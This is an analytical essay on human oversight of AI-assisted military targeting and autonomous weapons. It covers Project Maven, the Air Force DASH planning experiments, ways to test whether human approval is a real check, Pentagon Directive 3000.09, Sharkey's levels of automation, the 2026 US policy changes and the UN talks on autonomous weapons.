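The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to targeting. The technology company Palantir runs the resulting Maven Smart System, which brings data together on a digital map. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg journalist who wrote a book on the project, says in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026) that every US combatant command uses the system.

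Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin report that before 2026 an Army corps used Maven with 20 people to match a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had needed more than 2,000 support staff. According to Manson's figures in GZERO Media's *How the US military uses AI to "find, fix, and finish" targets* (2026), Maven could process about 1,000 targets a day before it included large language models and 5,000 afterwards.

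Democracy Now!'s *The AI War on Iran* quotes a stronger claim that Palantir's chief technology officer made during the 2026 war with Iran. He said one person had done the planning for about 2,000 targets in two weeks, twice as many as 50 to 100 people had planned in six months for the 2003 war. If that person worked 12 hours every day, each target got about five minutes. Palantir has an interest in impressive figures. The figure also describes planning, so other people may have spent longer on review.

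The US government said it had struck 11,000 targets in roughly the first month of the war, or about 350 a day. Giving each target half an hour of independent review would take 175 hours a day, the work of about 22 people on eight-hour shifts. The US military seems able to staff that, at least on average. Careful review is therefore possible even at a high rate of strikes, but commanders have to keep enough qualified people to do it.

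Manson describes an Army targeter who was sceptical at first but came to click "accept, accept, accept", with little idea of why the system had flagged each target. Manson's account shows that approval can become a habit, but not how common this is or whether the targets the man accepted were wrong. Critics at a hearing in Washington warned that targeting may outpace people's ability to authenticate it (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). The Pentagon says a human is always in the loop for critical decisions, according to a Bloomberg story carried by NDTV. However, the Pentagon's 2026 targeting doctrine anticipates systems in which AI starts an action and people monitor it.

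Human review can also fail when AI did not choose the target. A US missile strike on a school in Minab, Iran, killed more than 150 people. *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cites former officials and other sources who blamed the people who had built and checked a target list with outdated information. Satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, and public sources listed the school, but reviewers without that information had little reason to object. Software can also strengthen review. An automatic comparison with recent images or public maps might have given these reviewers a reason to object.

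Little public evidence shows whether Maven has made strikes safer. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) finds no evidence that it reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The partner version of the investigation, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), covers early use in Somalia. Bureau of AI's *Project Maven AI detection preceded a 2019 U.S. strike in Syria* notes that policy changes also contributed to the rise in deaths there, so the rise does not show that Maven caused it.

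### The Air Force's planning experiments

The US Air Force has published direct comparisons of people and AI in planning attacks rather than in deciding whether someone is a lawful target. It calls the experiments DASH, short for Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming.

In the U.S. Air Force's second DASH experiment, in August 2025, machines produced recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than teams without AI, according to Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement*. In one case, only 70% of the recommendations were valid. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* says one adjustment to the algorithm would have raised this above 90%.

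U.S. Air Force's *Human-machine teaming in battle management* gives results for the third experiment, held in September 2025:

| | People | AI tools |
|---|---|---|
| Time to produce plans | About 19 minutes | Under one minute |
| Viable and tactically valid plans | 48% | 97% for the best tool |

These figures may overstate the machines' advantage because they compare typical human performance with that of the best of several tools. Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026) points out that Air Force training does not usually cover such a scenario. Still, 48% is a poor result, and it is hard to argue that people should always make these plans unaided.

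Plans made by AI are still difficult to check. In Militarnyi's *Artificial Intelligence Creates Battle Plans Faster Than Humans Can*, an official said that the AI's errors were subtle, such as choosing the wrong sensor for the weather, and that people would still have to check its plans. If checking each plan took two minutes, checking 30 would take an hour, much longer than the 19 minutes people needed to produce plans themselves. The AI's speed therefore helps most when the reviewer can safely ignore most of its plans.

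### How to tell whether approval is real

Approval is a formality if the same strikes would go ahead without the reviewer. A high approval rate does not prove that approval is a formality, because a careful reviewer would also approve most targets proposed by an accurate system.

A high rejection rate is also not enough to show that review works. Suppose a system nominates 1,000 targets, of which 100 are wrong. One reviewer rejects 80 of the wrong targets and 20 of the right ones, which leaves 20 wrong targets among the 900 approved. Another rejects 100 targets at random, including about 10 wrong ones, which leaves about 90 wrong targets among the 900 approved. Both reviewers reject 10% of the targets, but the second does not make the list more accurate.

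Four measurements together would show much more:

| Measurement | What it would show | What is public |
|---|---|---|
| Rejection rate | Whether reviewers ever say no | Apparently no figures for Lavender or Maven |
| Time per case | Whether a proper check was possible | B.'s disputed 20 seconds for Lavender, and no review times for Maven |
| Errors caught | Whether review improves accuracy | Apparently no figures for either system, only results from experiments such as the one at West Point |
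| Independent information available | Whether reviewers could recognise an error | Conflicting accounts for Lavender, and one targeter's account for Maven |

The number of errors reviewers catch is the most important measurement and the hardest to obtain in war. After a strike, investigators may never learn whether the person killed was a militant, and if a reviewer rejects a target, nobody may find out whether the rejection was correct. Armed forces could put known errors into the nominations during exercises, as Olson and Sarter did with airline pilots, and count how many the reviewers catch. They have some reason to keep the details secret, but publishing an overall catch rate would reveal little about how a particular system chooses targets.

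On present evidence, officers' approval can become a formality, but this is not inevitable. The strongest account of this comes from officers who used Lavender, who say the army told them to treat its output as an order. If they are right, that policy was the main reason their approval was a weak check, and training them to resist automation bias would not have helped much. To strengthen it, the army would have had to give them the underlying intelligence, enough time to examine it and permission to reject the target.

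## Rules on human judgment over autonomous weapons

An officer's approval is a stronger check when his superiors require him to examine each target than when they require only a signature. The main rules on this for US weapons are in Directive 3000.09, a Pentagon policy that dates from November 2012. In *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy* (2023), Paul Scharre, who led the working group that drafted the original directive, treats the Pentagon's January 2023 revision as the first major update.

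### Three classes of weapon

The Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), classifies weapons by who selects the target. The examples here do not come from the directive.

| Class | Who selects the target | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous | An operator, who picks an individual target or a specific group | Patriot in semi-automatic mode |
| Autonomous | The weapon, once someone has activated it | A drone that searches an area for enemy radars and attacks any it finds |
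| Operator-supervised autonomous, a kind of autonomous weapon | The weapon, but operators can step in and end an engagement | Patriot in automatic mode |

A "specific group" means something like a particular formation of enemy tanks. An operator who tells a weapon to attack every tank of a certain model has not selected its targets, because a model is not a specific group.

The semi-autonomous class is broad. Software may find, track, identify and rank targets, choose when to fire and guide the missile, as long as an operator keeps control over which targets to attack. The directive does not specify how carefully the operator must choose, so a Patriot crew that accepts a wrong label within seconds or a targeter who clicks "accept" out of habit has still selected the target. The directive also applies only to weapons, which probably excludes software that only proposes targets.

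### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

The directive's central requirement is that the design of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate".

The directive also does not require a person to approve each shot. It permits autonomous weapons, which it defines as weapons that can attack "without further intervention by an operator" after activation. Permitting these weapons is compatible with requiring human judgement only if people can exercise that judgement beforehand, by deciding where, when and against what to activate the weapon.

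One provision of the directive resembles an approval design. A weapon must complete its engagements within a time and area consistent with what its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get further input from an operator, so it stops if nobody responds. But the directive sets no maximum time or area, so a commander who intends a weapon to search 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours can satisfy the provision.

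Autonomous weapons usually need approval from three senior officials before formal development, and again from three before they enter service. The under secretary for policy and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff take part both times. The directive exempts several kinds of weapon from this review:

- semi-autonomous weapons
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases or crewed vehicles against equipment ("materiel") in attacks that are very fast or involve many weapons at once
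- operator-supervised weapons that defend uncrewed vehicles against equipment
- weapons that use non-lethal, non-physical force, such as jamming, against equipment

A weapon designed to attack people would therefore need the review even if an operator could stop every attack. But the officials may approve a weapon that nobody supervises after activation. In urgent cases, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review.

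The 2012 version also barred semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed vehicles from selecting new targets by themselves if they lost contact with their operators. The 2023 version has no separate rule on this, although a drone that started selecting targets after losing contact would no longer fit the definition of semi-autonomous.

The revision lengthened the directive from 15 pages to 24. It added a flowchart and a working group to help officials through the review, but Breaking Defense reported that it imposed no major new limits. Human Rights Watch (2023) called the revision an inadequate response to the legal and ethical problems. *New US Policy on Autonomous Weapons Flawed*, from Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic, argues that the directive could make it easier to develop these weapons. That is plausible, since developers with a clear procedure to follow know what they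 have to do to win approval.

It is hard to judge whether the review restrains anyone. According to a 2019 Congressional Research Service report cited by Human Rights Watch, no weapon was known to have gone through it. Perhaps nobody had proposed a weapon that required review, or the reviews were secret, or the prospect of a review discouraged developers. A Pentagon official who took questions from campaigners in January 2023 would not comment on individual weapons.

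### The case for a ban

Two days before the Pentagon issued the original directive, Human Rights Watch and the Harvard clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a treaty banning fully autonomous weapons. It argued that software could not reliably tell civilians from fighters or weigh civilian deaths against military advantage, and lacked the compassion that sometimes restrains soldiers. It also argued that courts would struggle to hold anyone responsible for an attack that no person had chosen.

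The report counted some weapons with a person on the loop as fully autonomous because the supervision was too limited to matter. On this view, a veto does not count if the operator has no real chance to use it. Much of the research on operators supports this, but the report did not offer a test for when supervision becomes too limited.

The argument about software depends on its capabilities, which have improved since 2012. Some roboticists, notably Ronald Arkin, have argued that machines might eventually obey the law better than frightened soldiers do. The argument about responsibility is harder to answer with better engineering. After Patriot shot down the F/A-18 in 2003, the Army's board blamed the tactical director, while Hawley blamed the Army. A more accurate classifier would make such cases rarer, but it would not settle who should be held responsible for them.

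### Meaningful human control

In 2013 the British campaign group Article 36 proposed that the law require "meaningful human control" over attacks. Supporters of a treaty adopted the phrase, while the United States preferred "appropriate levels of human judgment", but neither phrase specifies how much control or judgment is enough.

In 2018, Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven, philosophers at Delft University of Technology, tried to make "meaningful human control" more precise by proposing two conditions. Under the "tracking" condition, the system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons, including moral ones, and to the relevant facts around it. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved in designing or using the system must understand what it can do and that others may rightly hold them responsible for its effects.

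Patriot's shooting down of the Tornado shows how the tracking and tracing conditions apply. Everyone involved had a strong reason not to fire on a British aircraft, but the system failed to track that reason because the computer's criteria for an anti-radiation missile were broad enough to include the Tornado. It is also doubtful that the tracing condition was met, because the crew did not understand how unreliable the computer's classification was, and the developers, who knew of misclassified radar tracks, had not warned them.

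Neither condition requires an operator to press a button. An operator who approves every shot may still lack meaningful control if he cannot tell good targets from bad ones. Auto-GCAS could satisfy both conditions even while the pilot is unconscious, because it pulls up for a reason he shares and engineers who understand it are answerable for it. The conditions are an improvement on counting the people in the loop, but they are difficult to apply as a legal rule because an inspector would have to decide which reasons are relevant and how well the system responds to them. Tracing could also lead to an engineer who worked on the system years before the attack and knows nothing about the battle.

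### Sharkey's five levels

Noel Sharkey, a British roboticist and a founder of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, took a more direct approach. He adapted the research on levels of automation to weapons and judged which levels were acceptable:

| Sharkey's level | How an attack starts | Nearest level on the 1978 scale | His verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A person deliberates about a target before starting any attack | 1 | Best |
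| 2 | Software lists targets and a person chooses among them | 2 | Acceptable if the person really deliberates |
| 3 | Software selects a target and a person has to approve it | 5 | Unacceptable |
| 4 | Software selects a target and a person has a restricted time to veto it | 6 | Unacceptable |
| 5 | Software selects a target and attacks without a person | 7 to 10 | Unacceptable |

His level 4 uses the 2000 model's wording, "restricted time", rather than the "plenty of time" of 1978. The difference matters because he objects partly to the hurry. Drawing on psychological research into fast and slow thinking, he argues that people who have to judge quickly tend to suppress doubt, look for confirmation and ignore missing evidence. A short veto period therefore encourages automation bias just when the operator most needs to question the machine.

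He also objects that, with a veto, the attack goes ahead if the operator does nothing. A 1977 treaty on the laws of war, which the United States has not joined, requires attackers to treat a person as a civilian when there is doubt. But an operator with a veto who is still unsure when time runs out has in effect allowed the attack. Something similar happened on *Vincennes*, where the label "assumed enemy" stood because nobody disproved it in time. More time would reduce this problem but not remove it, since the operator might still be unsure at the deadline.

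Sharkey also rejects approval, because people tend to accept what a computer suggests. Skitka's studies of students and Olson and Sarter's of pilots support him well. But the same weakness could affect his level 2, because an officer who chooses from a list cannot notice a mistake in how the software compiled it unless he has other information. An officer who spends half an hour on one proposed target may also deliberate far more than one who picks ten from a list in a minute. The conditions Sharkey attaches to the best level are more useful than the order of the levels. The person must understand the situation around the target at the time of the attack, think actively about whether to attack, have enough time to do so, and be able to suspend or abort the attack quickly.

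### The reply from missile defence

Some weapons cannot meet those conditions. Suppose a missile travels at 800 metres per second and a ship's radar detects it 24 kilometres away. It will arrive in 30 seconds. If the system needs 5 seconds to classify the missile and has to fire at least 10 seconds before impact, the crew has 15 seconds to decide. An alert operator might approve one shot in that time. If ten missiles arrive together, the operator has 1.5 seconds for each, and waiting for approval would probably mean losing the ship.

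This is a convincing argument against requiring approval for every shot. It also counts against relying on a veto, though it is often taken to support one, because the operator would have the same 1.5 seconds to veto each shot as to approve it. He could still switch the whole system off if it began firing at the wrong things. But for individual shots, the useful human decision comes earlier, when someone judges the threat serious enough to put the system in automatic mode.

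Sharkey allowed for defences of this kind by distinguishing weapons that react to incoming munitions, such as a ship's close-in gun, from weapons that search for targets. The directive's exemption for defence against fast or massed attacks covers mostly the same weapons, so there is less disagreement about missile defence than the public argument suggests.

The exemption is safest when almost nothing except a missile could trigger the weapon. In 2003, Patriot was defending against missiles in airspace full of friendly aircraft. The directive limits the exemption to "materiel" targets and leaves the definition of that word to a Pentagon dictionary. An aircraft is equipment, but it may have people in it. However the word is defined, a limit on intended targets does little to protect aircrew if the software mistakes their aircraft for a missile.

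### Control through command and planning

Merel Ekelhof, a Dutch researcher who studied how NATO air forces choose targets, argued that the debate pays too much attention to the person who releases the weapon. Her example is an F-16 pilot who drops a guided bomb on a planned target. Other people have already chosen the target, checked its legality, estimated the civilian harm, selected the bomb and supplied the coordinates. The pilot may not see the target through the clouds. If human control required the person who releases the weapon to verify the target personally, many ordinary air strikes would lack it.

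She concluded that control is spread across the whole organisation. This fits the earlier research. Sheridan's list of supervisory tasks starts with planning and instructing, which people can do without time pressure. For the same reason, the "contracts" in Britain's Cognitive Cockpit had pilots give their consent on the ground rather than in flight.

But a plan controls an attack only while its assumptions hold. Suppose an average of one civilian vehicle resembling the target enters each ten square kilometres every hour. A weapon that searches ten square kilometres for 20 minutes will encounter, on average, one such vehicle in every three searches. A weapon that searches 1,000 square kilometres for ten hours will encounter about 1,000 in a single search. The commander may plan both attacks equally carefully, but leaves far more decisions to the weapon in the second.

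Planning can also fail. The people who compiled the target list that included the school in Minab had plenty of opportunity to check it. Officers who used Lavender said their superiors had decided to accept its output without further checks. A thorough plan reduces the need for live supervision only if someone has checked the information in it and the weapon acts before much can change.

### US policy in 2026

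The Pentagon's new targeting doctrine, approved in April without public disclosure, treats AI that initiates actions as a future development. According to the Bloomberg report in NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, the doctrine says that a person initiates actions in current systems, but that the speed of future warfare "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems".

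The doctrine does not by itself authorise any weapon, and the Pentagon maintains that its AI does not select or strike targets autonomously. The phrase "human monitoring" is still worrying because it does not specify whether the person watching can stop an action, or how much time they have to do so. The doctrine acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas" and a need for ethical guidelines, but does not provide those guidelines.

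In June, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) gave the defense secretary 90 days to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review of it every year. The memorandum cites the rapid change in AI and the need for AI systems to respect the chain of command. The paragraph ordering the update does not mention operators or specify whether the rules should become stricter or looser.

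The deadline passed in early September, and it is unclear whether the Pentagon met it. No news of a new version seems to have appeared by early December, but an unannounced revision is possible, since the targeting doctrine took about two months to reach the press. The 2023 text remains the latest public version.

Congress began drafting its own rules. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) describes the annual defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished drafting on 10 June. The bill would write the directive's review process into law and add detail to "appropriate levels of human judgment". Weapons would have to allow operators to supervise them, intervene or end an attack, and take manual control if something failed. They would also have to give controllers adequate monitoring data and record the data and logic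 behind each choice of target. The bill would ban autonomous systems and AI from deciding to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon.

The committee also proposed a central record of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Researchers studying airline cockpits had long relied on similar records. The record would help the Pentagon learn from mistakes that did not kill anyone, but outsiders would benefit only if the Pentagon published some of the results.

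A committee draft has no legal force, and its provisions can change or be removed before a defence bill becomes law. The draft also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology and assigned much of the testing to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the department had asked to cut by two-thirds. Rules that depend on realistic testing will achieve little if the office lacks the staff to do it.

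Meanwhile, the Pentagon was organising itself to use more autonomous systems. In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced plans for an Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports that the command should begin operating by October 2027. The memo's mission statement covers building and sustaining affordable uncrewed forces quickly but does not mention supervision.

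The memo did set a December deadline for telling the services to create career fields for robotics. This could matter for oversight, because a dedicated career might keep people in these jobs long enough to gain expertise. Hawley had complained that the Army moved Patriot operators to other jobs before they became proficient.

### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty that restricts particularly cruel or indiscriminate weapons. Its members hold a full review only every five years, and they held one in Geneva in November 2026. A group of government experts had prepared "elements for an instrument", a possible basis for a treaty. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026) called for one year of negotiations on a binding agreement that would prohibit some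 autonomous weapons and regulate others.

Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed starting negotiations. Halfway through the conference, the campaign group Stop Killer Robots counted 98 countries in favour of a binding agreement (*98 States support a legally binding instrument on autonomous weapons*). But the convention works by consensus, so a majority is not enough.

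The conference ended on 21 November without binding rules or a commitment to negotiate them. Countries agreed to spend two more years "elaborating" on a possible accord, with a deadline of 2028, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Nations agree to extend U.N. talks on AI killer robots* (2026). Activists blamed Russia and the United States for blocking stronger language. Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's head of disarmament, called the outcome a "significant achievement" but admitted that it fell short of the binding deal Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted that year.

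The two sides may be closer on substance than the result suggests. The campaigners' proposal to ban some weapons and regulate others leaves room for missile defence, and the United States already has a policy that requires human judgement. They disagree strongly about whether other countries should be able to hold a government to such a policy. The Pentagon can revise or waive its own directive, but it could not change a treaty alone.

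### How much the rules use the research

The researchers who studied operators identified fairly specific problems. The directive addresses some of them, and the published account of the Senate draft adds a little:

| Problem in the research | Directive 3000.09 | Senate committee's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Operators mistake the mode or what the system will do next | The interface has to show which actions fall to the operator and which to the system, and give feedback on its status | Adequate monitoring data |
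| Crews cannot handle unusual cases | The services certify operators' training and review it periodically | No detail reported |
| A veto comes too late | No minimum time | A means of intervening, but no reported minimum time |
| People accept wrong advice | Technology that relevant staff can understand and audit | Records of how the system chose targets |
| One person supervises too many weapons | No limit | No limit reported |

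The directive's rules on interfaces are its most specific. If the Patriot batteries had met them in 2003, the tactical director might have known that readying a launcher would allow the system to fire. The directive also requires clear procedures for switching functions off, which the crew at Nagoya lacked.

The services must also train operators to understand a system's limits under realistic conditions, including what an enemy might do to it. This is close to what Hawley wanted, but the Tornado shootdown showed that certification is useful only if its standard is adequate.

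The directive is weaker on time. To count as operator-supervised, a weapon must be designed to let operators end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". Like the 1978 wording, "plenty of time", this excludes systems that never give operators enough time. But the directive does not require anyone to measure how long operators take to recognise a mistake, or to include delays in the radio link. A designer could therefore test only whether the stop button works within a second when the tester already knows he has to press it.

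A better test would plant known errors, as Olson and Sarter did, in a simulation that runs at realistic speed with a normal crew. This test would fit in the directive's senior review, where senior officials must verify, before a new autonomous weapon enters service, that tests have "demonstrated" that its interface and training allow appropriate human judgement. Supervised defences against fast or massed attacks are exempt from this review, although they give an operator the least time to notice a mistake. They still have to pass ordinary testing.
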